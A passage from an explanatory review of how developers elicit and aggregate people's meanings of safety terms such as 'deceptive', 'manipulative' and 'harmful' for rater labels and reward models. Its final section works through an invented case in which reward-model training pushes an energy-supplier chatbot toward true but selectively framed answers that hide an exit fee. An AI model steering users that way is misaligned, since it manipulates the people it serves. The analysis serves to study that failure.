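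None of these studies tested "manipulative", but a rater might use the word in two senses. Suppose a nurse asks a frightened child about his dog so that he won't notice the needle. The rater might say that she manipulated him in a sense, since she steered his attention without telling him, but that she didn't *really* manipulate him, because she was looking after him. Suppose also that an office worker uses carefully chosen true facts to turn colleagues against a rival. The nurse may be more manipulative than the office worker if the rater is judging concealment, but less so if the rater is judging respect for the other person. A single question about which of them is more manipulative would mix the two senses, just as it can mix typicality with severity.

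A developer can ask raters separate questions about the method ("Did the speaker hide what she was doing?") and the value ("Did she treat the listener with respect?"), whether or not "manipulative" has a dual character. If a rater changes her answer to only one of them, the developer can tell whether she was reconsidering the method or the value.

### How to tell that someone stands by a meaning

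There is no standard test of endorsement, but several checks could each catch a different kind of failure. Suppose Marta now defines deception as any remark a person makes to leave a false impression.

The most familiar check is to look for counterexamples, such as the surprise party, or a novelist who writes a letter in the voice of a dead soldier, jokingly tells a friend it is real, and admits the truth half a minute later. Marta passes if she accepts what her definition implies about these cases, or if she changes the definition and can explain why. She could also accept the implications out of stubbornness and still pass, so the researcher should ask for her reasons as well as her answers.

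Another check is to ask Marta again after a month, without showing her her first answers. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every yes-or-no label would still repeat about half of them, so if Marta repeats 75% of hers, she may have a settled view of only half the cases and be guessing at the rest. Even highly consistent answers don't prove that she has thought them through, since people can hold a prejudice for life without examining it.

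What people mean by a word should also hold up after they hear arguments about it. The researcher could give Marta the best argument for calling the gearbox answer deception, then the best argument against, and give other people the same arguments in the opposite order. If people's final answers mostly follow whichever argument came last, the researcher has learned very little about what they mean by deception.

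The hardest check may be applying the rule to oneself. Marta once sold a sofa with a broken spring. When the buyer asked about its condition, she said truthfully that her family had loved it for years, but didn't mention the spring. If she says her case was different, she has to name a difference that would also excuse the car seller if it applied to him.

Marta's definition includes a purpose, so applying the rule to an AI system again raises the question of whether a chatbot can intend anything. If she thinks it can't, then by her definition no chatbot can deceive anyone, even one that talks a pensioner out of his savings. She might accept that and call the harm something else, or she might decide that, for chatbots, only the impression left by the reply matters. People who read about the hotel receptionist judged the human and robot versions much alike, which hints that many would like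 one rule for both, although nobody asked them to choose a rule.

### Whether thinking harder changes the answer

If people give the same answers before and after reflection, a developer can use their first answers and save the expense of having them reflect. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether reflection changes people's answers to four well-known philosophical cases. They were replying to philosophers who dismiss surveys of ordinary people because they think participants answer too quickly. One of these philosophers, Antti Kauppinen, distinguishes surface intuitions, or gut reactions, from the robust intuitions of competent and careful speakers.

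In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that has been broken for days and happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, but many other people say she does. In another case, Kate has studied for a history exam, but her mind goes blank when she is asked when Queen Elizabeth died. She answers 1603 without much conviction, which is correct. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Yet in the control groups, more than 80% of those asked whether Kate knew the date said yes, compared with about 30% of those asked whether she believed it.

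Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making people think harder and compared them with a control group that simply answered. One group had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering. Another was told that a "right" answer would double their pay, and a third that they would have to explain their answer in detail. The fourth group solved a math puzzle first, a common way to get people to think analytically.

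Across five experiments with just over 1,800 people, the researchers made 18 comparisons with a control group. They report a change in two, both in the second experiment on Wanda's clock, where participants moved away from the philosophers' answer. This probably overstates the effect. In their figures, the difference is clear for payment (p = 0.004) but not for giving reasons (p = 0.15), and in the first experiment both had seemed to push people slightly the other way. With 18 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one false positive is expected by chance. Participants who took longer without being told to also answered much like those who were quick.

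The experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. In Kate's case, the researchers excluded 233 people who failed an attention or comprehension check and analysed the other 385. The control group may therefore have been more careful than typical hurried raters, in which case a delay would have had less room to improve their answers.

These results give developers reason to doubt that a timer or a bonus will turn quick labels into considered ones. But the four cases are about knowledge, belief and what names refer to, and moral judgments may respond differently. Kneer and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Pizarro and colleagues in which asking people for their most rational, objective opinion changed how they judged acts whose results came about in an unusual way. Labelling also involves facts that a rater can look up. A rater who spends an extra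 minute checking a recommended dose may find an error and change her label without changing her idea of harm.

Kneer and colleagues call reflection "thin" when it consists of time, effort and attention. Kauppinen means a thicker kind, a conversation in which the philosopher varies the example, draws out what an answer implies and offers other ways to interpret it. Kneer and colleagues admit that they didn't test this, but they argue that defenders of thick reflection must explain why it matters, and can't simply define reflection so that every inconvenient survey answer counts as unreflective.

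*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) describes three newer experiments on one of the same puzzles. People are readier to say that an executive knew his policy would make films worse than that he knew it would make them better. On one account, this difference is a mistake people make when the side effect is bad. The researchers tried to reduce mistakes by showing participants both versions together, giving them a test of reflective thinking, and explaining the effect to them. They present the work as a challenge to that account. Telling people about a pattern in their own answers is closer to real argument than making them wait 40 seconds, and if the pattern persists afterwards, it is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

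### Letting a language model ask the questions

Kauppinen's kind of conversation takes a skilled questioner and a lot of time, but a language model can question thousands of people at once. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried having a language model ask the questions, using a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They recruited 388 people and studied three topics: which online articles a person would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

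Participants spent up to five minutes answering questions from GPT-4. Depending on the version, GPT-4 invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, and for the articles some labelled examples instead. GPT-4 then read what each person had written and predicted that person's answers to new cases. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so if it put the chance of a "yes" at 80% and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

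GATE gave better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten settings, or seven when speed also counted toward the score. The yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, but the study was too small to rule out chance on the stolen bread topic, which is the closest to a safety judgment. Participants generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring.

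In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On this topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' written paragraphs than with no information about the person. Li and colleagues say this could be noise, but they also suspect that people don't fully understand their own preferences, particularly on technical subjects. The same problem arises with the much more familiar word "lie". Some English speakers define a lie as a false statement, but also call a statement a lie if the speaker believed it was false and it happened to be true.

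However, GATE's score measures how well GPT-4 predicts a person's next few verdicts, so a high score shows only that GPT-4 has captured the applied concept. The participant who accepted ".edu" may have realised that the written rule was too narrow or may have given the second answer carelessly, and the score would be the same in either case. To learn which answer the participant endorses, GPT-4 would have to point out the conflict and ask.

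Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's views. Participants who had answered its questions gave much the same pattern of answers to the new cases as those who had written a paragraph. This is some evidence that GPT-4 did not steer people, but it also suggests that five minutes of questions prompted little rethinking. Because the comparison was between groups, it could have missed changes in individual views that cancelled out.

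The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and today's models could probably ask sharper questions. That version could imitate invented people's answers well enough for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions. Better models may have narrowed that gap, but a developer can't learn from an imitation what a real person would say after being challenged.

### Groups, graphs and votes

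In STELA, a project published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers held a series of discussions with members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States and asked them to talk through particular outputs from language models. The researchers concluded that this brought out norms that people had not put into words before. A group has an advantage over a lone rater because another member may know a counterexample from her own life. But small discussion groups can't show how common a view is, and they produce norms for an assistant's behaviour, which are not yet definitions of "harmful" or "manipulative".

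Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute introduced *moral graph elicitation* in 2024. Each participant reads a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one for advice about an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond. A language model then asks questions to find the value behind the answer and writes it on a card. Other participants see pairs of cards and decide whether a person who moved from the first value to the second would have become wiser. Each such judgment adds an arrow to a graph, and the values with the most support from these arrows are the ones to train on.

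The arrows come closer to endorsement than a vote for a favourite card, because they record changes that people regard as improvements. Marta's move from "don't say false things" to "don't leave false impressions" could be one such change. In a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, about 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. These figures are encouraging for a public consultation, but they don't show that participants would draw the same arrows a month later, or that they would have chosen the same values if a person had written the cards.

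In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants could submit statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant saw only a few dozen statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. They then trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model and did about as well at language and mathematics.

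This work went further than STELA because it used the public's answers to train a model. But it is a weaker way of reaching reflective answers, since participants voted on short statements and couldn't reply to one another. Two people who both support "The AI should not be manipulative" may also mean different things by "manipulative".

More recent work has moved from general principles to particular tasks. OpenAI's CoVal rubrics, for instance, apply to one prompt at a time.

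### Repairing a mismatch during the task

*Alignment Games*, a framework by three Stanford researchers, describes how a person and an AI system could discover partway through a task that they understand a word differently. Its main example is a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has in mind bold shapes and less text, but the system adds bright colours and cartoons. If the person complains that the result is too childish, the system has to guess whether the problem is the colours, the lettering or the pictures.

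In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer propose that the system should show how it is interpreting a word so that the person can correct the interpretation directly. This interpretation, which they call a frame, lists the attributes that matter for the task, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, what is off limits, and which considerations take priority when they conflict. The person can change the information the system works from ("This will hang in a school hallway"), prompt it to reason differently ("Imagine a child seeing this from far away") or edit the frame itself ("Readability matters more than novelty"). After each change, the person looks at the result and decides whether the remaining difference matters, since the person and the system need to agree only on what affects the task.

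Suppose a developer asks an AI judge to flag manipulative replies, and it flags a message that comforts a widow. The frame it displays for "manipulative" includes emotional language, urgency and flattery. The developer removes emotional language, adds the hiding of relevant facts, and gives the comforting message as a counterexample. She tries the judge on new replies. If it misses an assistant that uses guilt to keep a user talking, she has removed too much, so she restores emotional language, but only when it serves to stop someone from leaving. In the process, she may discover that her own first definition was wrong.

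Nobody has yet tested whether this works better than rewriting a prompt. Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework over more than 200 hours of discussion and illustrate it with problems users had reported in three earlier systems, for writing quizzes, making computer art and drafting essays. They call these illustrations reinterpretations and say they can't be sure a conceptual mismatch caused the original problems. The judge could also display the corrected frame and still flag condolences because, as they warn, a frame shown on screen does not faithfully show what happens inside the model.

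Two parties can also agree on a definition without endorsing it. The developer could settle with the judge on one that lets them meet a deadline but that neither she nor any user would defend. And a fix that suits one task may be wrong for the next.

### Who steers the reflection

The best argument for using reflective answers is that people's first answers contain errors they want to correct. A rater who calls a reply harmless and then learns that it recommends a dangerous dose will want to change her label. Another may notice that she applies a double standard, calling a remark manipulative when a salesman makes it but charming when a friend does. A reward model trained on the original labels would learn both the mistake and the double standard.

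But someone else usually chooses where people's reflection starts. A facilitator who opens with the surprise party encourages the group to think of deception as something that can be kind, while opening with the forged statements encourages the opposite view. The most articulate speaker may also win over people who had good reasons to disagree but couldn't express them. A language model that interviews people individually avoids this problem, but any slant it has affects every interview it conducts, whereas a human facilitator's slant affects only one group.

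Asking raters for reasons can also make their judgments worse. A review by Lerner and Tetlock, cited by Kneer and colleagues, found that people who expect to justify a judgment often consider more evidence and anticipate objections, but that accountability also strengthens some biases. A rater who has to defend her label may choose the one that is easiest to defend, and "the statement was true" is easier to defend than "something about it felt wrong".

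Reflection may also leave a bias untouched if everyone shares it. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, argues that reflective equilibrium tends to favour the status quo when people are under the influence of an ideology. Adjusting principles to fit verdicts does little to correct a bias that shaped both. In an office where managers have always belittled junior staff, for example, someone could think for hours about the word "bullying" without applying it to her own manager. Haslanger sees consciousness raising as one way out, because it can give people a new understanding of their social world. But a group that frees its members from one prejudice can still talk them into another, and Haslanger adds that only some of the practices that seem to raise consciousness are warranted.

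A developer can at least find out how much the process influenced the answers. It could assign facilitators and opening examples at random, and ask participants for private answers before the discussion, straight afterwards and a month later. Changes that last, and that go in the same direction whoever leads the discussion, are more likely to come from the reasons people heard. The developer should count groups as well as people. Suppose 60 people discuss the gearbox answer in ten groups of six, and every group ends up unanimous, with four groups judging it deceptive and six judging it not deceptive. The result is closer to ten independent answers than to 60.

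Some disagreements will remain even when the process is fair. After considering every counterexample and argument, Lena may still hold that a buyer who wants to know about the gearbox should ask about it. Tom may hold just as firmly that a seller deceives a worried buyer by answering with something cheerful but irrelevant. Each would judge their own conduct the same way, and neither is confused. A developer who wants one score for the seller's answer still has to decide whose meaning to use, or how to combine them.

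## How raters differ when they label safety data

Before choosing between two raters' meanings of a word such as "harmful", a developer needs to know that the meanings differ. Much of the evidence is already in the large sets of labels that companies and universities collect to train and test safety classifiers. Each label shows how one person applied the word to one text, so a few hundred labels from the same person are good evidence of what that person means by it in practice. The evidence is imperfect because a label also depends on the instructions and on how carefully the rater read the text.

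### Own understanding or a given definition

Bai and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers which of two replies was more harmful, and mostly let them decide what "harmful" meant. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach *descriptive* annotation, which records what different people think. In *prescriptive* annotation, the developer writes a definition and asks every rater to apply it, even those who would define the word differently. Röttger and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance which of the two they want.

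Whether a project is descriptive or prescriptive affects how to interpret a disagreement. Suppose two raters disagree about whether the car seller's remark about last winter was deceptive. In a descriptive project, both labels can be accurate, because each reports the rater's own view. In a prescriptive project, either one rater has misapplied the definition or the definition doesn't settle the case. Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons descriptively but trained a single reward model on all the workers' answers, so any differences in what the workers meant became noise in the training.

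Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations*, found that raters distinguished between "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" comments, although researchers often treat the three words as interchangeable. The definitions the raters received helped to explain the differences in their labels.

Guidelines can also change the reasons people give. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people each judge about 50 AI-generated images, and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. The guidelines influenced both which images people flagged and the moral judgments behind their explanations. One image, made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", shows a man who seems covered in blood. Most raters ticked "violent", but one commented that although some people might see violence, it was described as paint, a doubt that a tick alone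 could not record.

Wang and colleagues asked raters separately how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. The raters consistently expected more harm to others than to themselves. If the only question on a form is "Is this harmful?", each rater can choose which of the two questions to answer. The raters' comments may not represent the whole group, since they were optional and a third of the raters left none.

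### How much depends on the request and how much on the rater

Raters who use their own understanding of a word may still agree on most cases. To measure how much they agree, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest potential harm). The researchers gave one example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with trafficking children for 100, and told the raters to use their own values for everything in between.

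Many safety datasets consist largely of obvious cases, which make raters seem to agree more than they do. Li and colleagues therefore used a language model to turn each of 5,692 existing test requests into eleven versions, from harmless to plainly harmful. In one series, the mildest version is a question about the legal steps for buying a gun, and the most harmful is a request for a guide to smuggling guns. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 requests, mostly from the middle of the range. Raters' scores rose with the level of harm each version was meant to have (a rank correlation of 0.59), and they disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper middle of the range.

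Other models then marked each request for dozens of features, such as criminal activity, physical harm or a right to privacy. These features explained 27.3% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' traits, such as education, politics and moral values, explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

Raters can disagree substantially even when their traits explain little of the variation in scores. Suppose one rater gives every request about drugs an 80 and every request for insults a 20, and another does the reverse. They are 60 points apart on every request, but if there are equally many of each kind, both average 50. An analysis based on raters' traits alone can explain only differences in their average scores, so it would miss this disagreement. Li and colleagues note that their design limits how much of the variation traits can explain, because most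 of it lies between requests. When they let the effect of a trait depend on the request, they found several small effects. For example, political affiliation was related to how much weight raters gave to harm to children. But each person rated each request only once, so the data can't separate firm disagreement between raters from inconsistency in a single rater's judgments.

People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The result for liberals is surprising because McGrath and Haslam found that liberals had broader concepts of harm. One possible reason is that McGrath and Haslam asked about people who suffer bullying or prejudice, while these raters judged requests to a chatbot, and someone can take bullying seriously but see little harm in a chatbot answering awkward questions about guns.

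Of the request features, harm to children, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, and psychological and social harm with lower ones. Raters presumably don't think that psychological harm makes a request safer. The analysis estimates each feature's effect while holding the others fixed, and a model rather than a person labelled which requests could cause psychological harm. It seems reasonable to conclude, as Li and colleagues do, that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to psychological or institutional ones.

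The design may also have hidden some psychological harm. Raters saw only the requests, and the instructions told them to imagine that the assistant gives a helpful and accurate response. That is enough for raters to see the danger in a request for a gun-smuggling guide. But if a lonely user types "I should probably go to bed", any harm depends on what the assistant says next. Li and colleagues chose requests so that the ratings wouldn't depend on a particular assistant, and they acknowledge that this misses some of the harm in real conversations. Because a reward model scores replies, a developer can't directly apply the low weight this study found for psychological harm.

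### Where labels conflict

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, collected labels for replies. Their study at Microsoft covers twelve kinds of harm to disabled people, identified with the help of workshops involving more than 100 people with disabilities. In one example, a blind user asks how to cook an egg, and the assistant tells him to check whether it is done by touching the hot pan.

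Four raters with personal experience of disability first scored 175 requests for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Some were much stricter than others, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve kinds of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). They then labelled 525 replies as harmful or safe, with two raters per reply. The two raters agreed on 73% of the replies, but because most replies were safe, they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.31. For replies to requests about pity or glorification it was 0.09, barely better than chance.

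The four raters may rank harms in the same order but draw the boundary in different places, as Lena and Tom do. The results don't quite show this, because the scores were for requests and the labels were for replies. Raters can also rank twelve broad kinds of harm the same way and still disagree a lot about individual requests.

A fifth rater, an expert in testing AI systems for failures, settled the 143 disputes and judged 57 of those replies harmful. The original raters had agreed on about 67 harmful replies, so almost half of the final "harmful" labels depended on one person's concept of harm. Someone who saw only the final labels couldn't tell which labels those were.

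Labels can also change when new raters go through an old dataset. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students relabel requests from WildGuardMix, a popular safety dataset. The students wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to get from each request and chose one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". When the researchers reduced the four labels to safe and harmful, the new label differed from the original for 27.5% of the requests. About 15% went from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe.

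Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so this doesn't mean that more than a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabeled. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the training data and kept only the requests that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. The original dataset marks about 70% of these as adversarial, meaning the user may have disguised the request, for instance as part of a role-playing game. The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial requests and 7.0% of the others.

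The new labels are not necessarily better than the old ones. The students agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.55), and writing down the user's aim may also have changed how they judged the request. Ferrao and colleagues compared classifiers that differed only in their training labels. The classifier trained on the students' labels scored 0.811 on a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, compared with 0.800 for the one trained on the original labels. The gain is small, and the test relied on labels from other datasets, whose raters had their own concepts of harm.

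Asking raters what they think the user wants can also show when they disagree only about the user's intention. In one example, a user requested an insult for someone with a hairy back. A student wrote that the user wanted ways to insult someone and labelled the request completely harmful. Another rater with the same idea of harm might assume the user was teasing an old friend and label the request safe.

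### Three causes of disagreement

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study done at Apple, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues try to separate three causes of conflicting labels. A rater may get the task wrong, for example by judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it forbids offensive language without saying whether a teacher may quote it. Or raters may disagree about what is harmful because they have different values. Developers can reduce mistakes by training the raters and ambiguity by rewriting the policy, but if the raters' values differ, someone has to decide how to take the different views into account.

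Asking all the raters to explain their labels would be expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels, using what they call an *Annotator Policy Model*. They build one in four steps:

1. A language model reads a set of conversations and lists everything in them that bears on safety. The researchers then merge similar entries, so "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". One of their lists had 483 entries.
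2. Another model marks which entries apply to each conversation. The marks are supposed to be plain facts, such as "mentions a weapon" or "the chatbot changes the subject", and leave open whether the conversation is harmful.
3. The researchers fit a simple statistical model that predicts one rater's labels from the marks. It treats a conversation as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm.
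4. They compare the models fitted to different people and look for rules that appear in only one of them.

One version uses the same kind of formula as the prototype models that Isern-Mas and Hannikainen fitted to judgments of self-deception. Each entry that applies adds its weight to a starting value, and a higher total means a higher chance of an "unsafe" label. The weights can't be negative, so no entry can lower that chance. Suppose one rater has a starting value of −3, a weight of 2 for a mention of a weapon and a weight of 2.5 for step-by-step instructions. She then has a 27% chance of labeling a conversation unsafe if it only mentions a weapon, and an 82% chance if it also gives instructions. The other version is closer to their classical models. It is a set of rules, such as "the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and meeting any one of them is enough for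 an "unsafe" label.

To check the method, the researchers first used language models as raters. They told one to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered this difference from the labels alone. For five language models without these instructions, the fitted models predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels correctly on two datasets. In the worst case, they identified fewer than half of the texts that the rater had labeled unsafe.

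Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each labelled the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to labels from safety experts. Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well, which the researchers class as a misunderstanding of the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to ambiguity in the policy, which doesn't specify whether such replies are acceptable.

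Some researchers treat differences in how demographic groups rate safety as differences in values. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to see this reply as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Here too, people are objecting to a chatbot that changes the subject. The researchers attribute the objection to ambiguity when individual raters make it and to values when a generation does. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the two are often hard to tell apart, and that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who counts the user's words against the chatbot seems to have misread the instructions, but may have understood them and disagreed.

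Trying the remedies one at a time would help distinguish the causes of disagreement. A developer could first remind the raters to judge only the reply and collect new labels, then add a sentence to the policy about changing the subject and collect labels again. A disagreement that disappears after the reminder probably came from a mistake, and one that disappears after the new sentence probably came from ambiguity in the policy. Any disagreement that remains may reflect different values. Oesterling and colleagues leave this follow-up to future work.

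### How many meanings one word can have

If raters mean different things by a word, a developer will want to know how many meanings they have in mind. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count the versions of some ordinary concepts that people hold. They asked roughly 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant judged 36 pairs for a single animal or American politician, saw every pair twice, and guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

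Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two participants picked at random agreed on only about 50% of the questions, the rate expected by chance. Most of the disagreement therefore reflected stable differences between participants. A statistical model that favors fewer groups sorted participants by the similarity of their answers, producing 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

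Some versions of a concept are probably so rare that nobody in the sample has them. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a place. If an ecologist catches many species only once, there are probably others still to find. The basic formula is

total ≈ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with only one member, and f₂ is the number with two. If a sample of 90 people forms 12 groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate for the whole population is about 16. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers.

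Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still agree about which animals are penguins, so the study's ten to thirty versions of "penguin" are not separate definitions. Safety labels mostly concern whether something belongs in a category, and there may be far fewer versions of that judgment. However, responses about politicians fell into more groups than responses about animals, and people may differ even more over an abstract word such as "manipulative". The study didn't test any safety words.

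On most questions, participants expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, regardless of how many actually did. Even those who gave an answer that almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. If raters and developers assume that everyone means the same thing by "deceptive", they have no reason to discuss what the developer means by it.

Averaging labels from people with different concepts can produce a concept that none of them has. Suppose 100 raters label four versions of the sale of a car with a failing gearbox. Half of them think deception requires an intention to deceive, and the other half think it requires someone to end up with a false belief.

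| What happened | "Yes" from raters who require intent | "Yes" from raters who require a false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller hides the fault and fools the buyer. | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| The seller tries to hide the fault, but the buyer is a mechanic and notices it. | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| The seller doesn't know about the fault, and the buyer believes him when he says the car is sound. | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
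| The seller tells the buyer about the fault. | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Every rater thinks that one of the two middle sales is clearly deceptive and the other clearly isn't, but raters split evenly on which one. If deceptive is labelled 1 and not deceptive 0, each sale's average label is 0.5. A classifier trained on these labels will learn to predict 0.5 for both sales, because that prediction gives the smallest loss.

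If the developer uses the classifier as a filter, the cut-off determines which definition the filter applies. A cut-off of 0.6 blocks only the first sale, so the filter requires both an intention and a false belief. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 blocks the first three sales, so either an intention or a false belief is enough. None of the 100 raters holds either definition, and the developer may think the cut-off only changes how strict the filter is.

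A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If a single rater switched from requiring a false belief to requiring intent, the vote on both middle sales would go 51 to 49, and the dataset would record one group's definition as though everybody shared it. The developer could keep each rater's labels and look for groups of raters before combining the labels. Alternatively, the developer could ask raters about the intention and the false belief separately, then decide openly which of the two the word should require.

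### Whether language models can stand in for raters

Collecting hundreds of labels from each of many people is slow and expensive. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes, and a researcher can prompt it with a description of a different invented person each time. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether populations simulated this way are as varied as real ones.

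The researchers used the questions about animals and politicians, along with an earlier task in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word and later chose again. If a person picks similar colours for "optimism" both times but other people pick very different ones, people have different associations with the word. If one person's two choices differ as much as the choices of two different people, everyone may share the same vague association. The researchers therefore based their score for variety on the gap between the variation across people and the variation within one person's choices. The score averaged 15.8 for people.

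Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of language models. In each pair, one model had received alignment training and the other had received less or none. Alignment training uses feedback from people or other AI systems to make a model's answers more acceptable. No model matched the human score for colours, and only a few models without the extra training matched people on the similarity questions. Alignment training generally reduced variety, although some models based on Google's Gemma were exceptions. The colour score fell by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with 15.8. On the similarity questions, the estimated probability that a population has more than one version of a concept fell by about eight percentage points. For people, that probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

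Describing invented people did not fix this. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased the variety of answers more than describing a person's age, job and home town did. The simulated people often disagreed, but their answers seldom formed the stable groups that appear among real people. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and neither task involved safety words, so the results may not hold for today's models or for labels such as "harmful".

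Li and colleagues tested whether language models can predict an individual rater's judgments of harm. They gave the models 100 of a rater's 150 ratings and had them predict the rest. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 26 points when it saw no ratings and 25 when it saw the group's averages. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1. A model can evidently learn something about a person's concept of harm, but it needs many of that person's answers and still makes large errors. Some models also declined to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused about 15% of the time, which would distort the results if it mostly refused on the most harmful requests.

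The errors may also be worse for some people than for others. Kim and colleagues cite research by Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, who found that language models consistently underestimate harm compared with disabled raters. A language model asked to answer as a Deaf user might overlook the harms that a Deaf rater would notice.

Language models may be more useful for testing the wording of a prescriptive definition. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label a dataset that came without detailed guidelines, and each pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the texts. A developer could have several models apply a draft definition of "manipulative" to chatbot replies and look at the replies they label differently. Some of these might reveal that the definition is unclear, for example about whether it covers a chatbot that keeps changing the subject when a user tries to leave. The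 developer could then clarify the definition before asking people to apply it.

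## From elicited meaning to a trained reward model

Suppose a developer has asked people what "manipulative" means and has arrived at a definition that most of them endorse. The developer turns people's lists and ratings into a *codebook*, which is a set of named categories, and then turns the codebook into a rubric or instructions for raters. The raters label answers, and the reward model is trained on those labels, not on the definition. Part of the meaning can be lost at every step.

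### A true answer that steers

In this invented example, Nina asks her energy supplier's chatbot whether she should switch to a fixed tariff. In one answer, the chatbot tells her that prices rose in three of the last four winters, that a fixed tariff would protect her from another rise, and that many customers have already switched. All of this is true, but it leaves out a £150 exit fee and a forecast that prices will fall. A second, balanced answer includes the same facts, the fee and the forecast.

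The developer built the codebook from free lists of kinds of manipulation. It contains lying, threats, guilt-tripping, flattery and false urgency, but not choosing which true facts to show, because nobody listed it. People may still regard this as manipulation and just not have thought of it, since they clearly judge misleading truths to be deceptive when a researcher shows them some. The codebook doesn't distinguish what people forgot from what they meant to exclude.

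The rubric gives an answer up to one point for persuasiveness and subtracts a point for each codebook tactic it uses. The steering answer scores 1.0. The balanced answer scores 0.5, because the fee and the forecast weaken the case for switching. A rater who feels uneasy about the steering answer has no way to record that. If the reward model learns these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the 0.5 difference into a 0.62 probability that the steering answer is preferred.

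To fix this, the developer would have to add the missing category to the codebook and also decide how many points to deduct for an omission, which a list of categories doesn't specify. A penalty of 0.3 would leave the steering answer ahead, while a penalty of 0.8 would reduce its chance of winning to 43%. Severity ratings could show that people mind hidden fees more than flattery, but not how much persuasiveness would make up for a hidden fee.

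A probability of 0.62 may sound like a mild preference. But the assistant's training pushes it towards higher scores, and the only thing holding it back is usually a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. In theory, the best trade-off between the two multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score / λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model gives Nina the two answers equally often and never gives any other, the trained assistant will steer her this often:

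| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Share of steering answers |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
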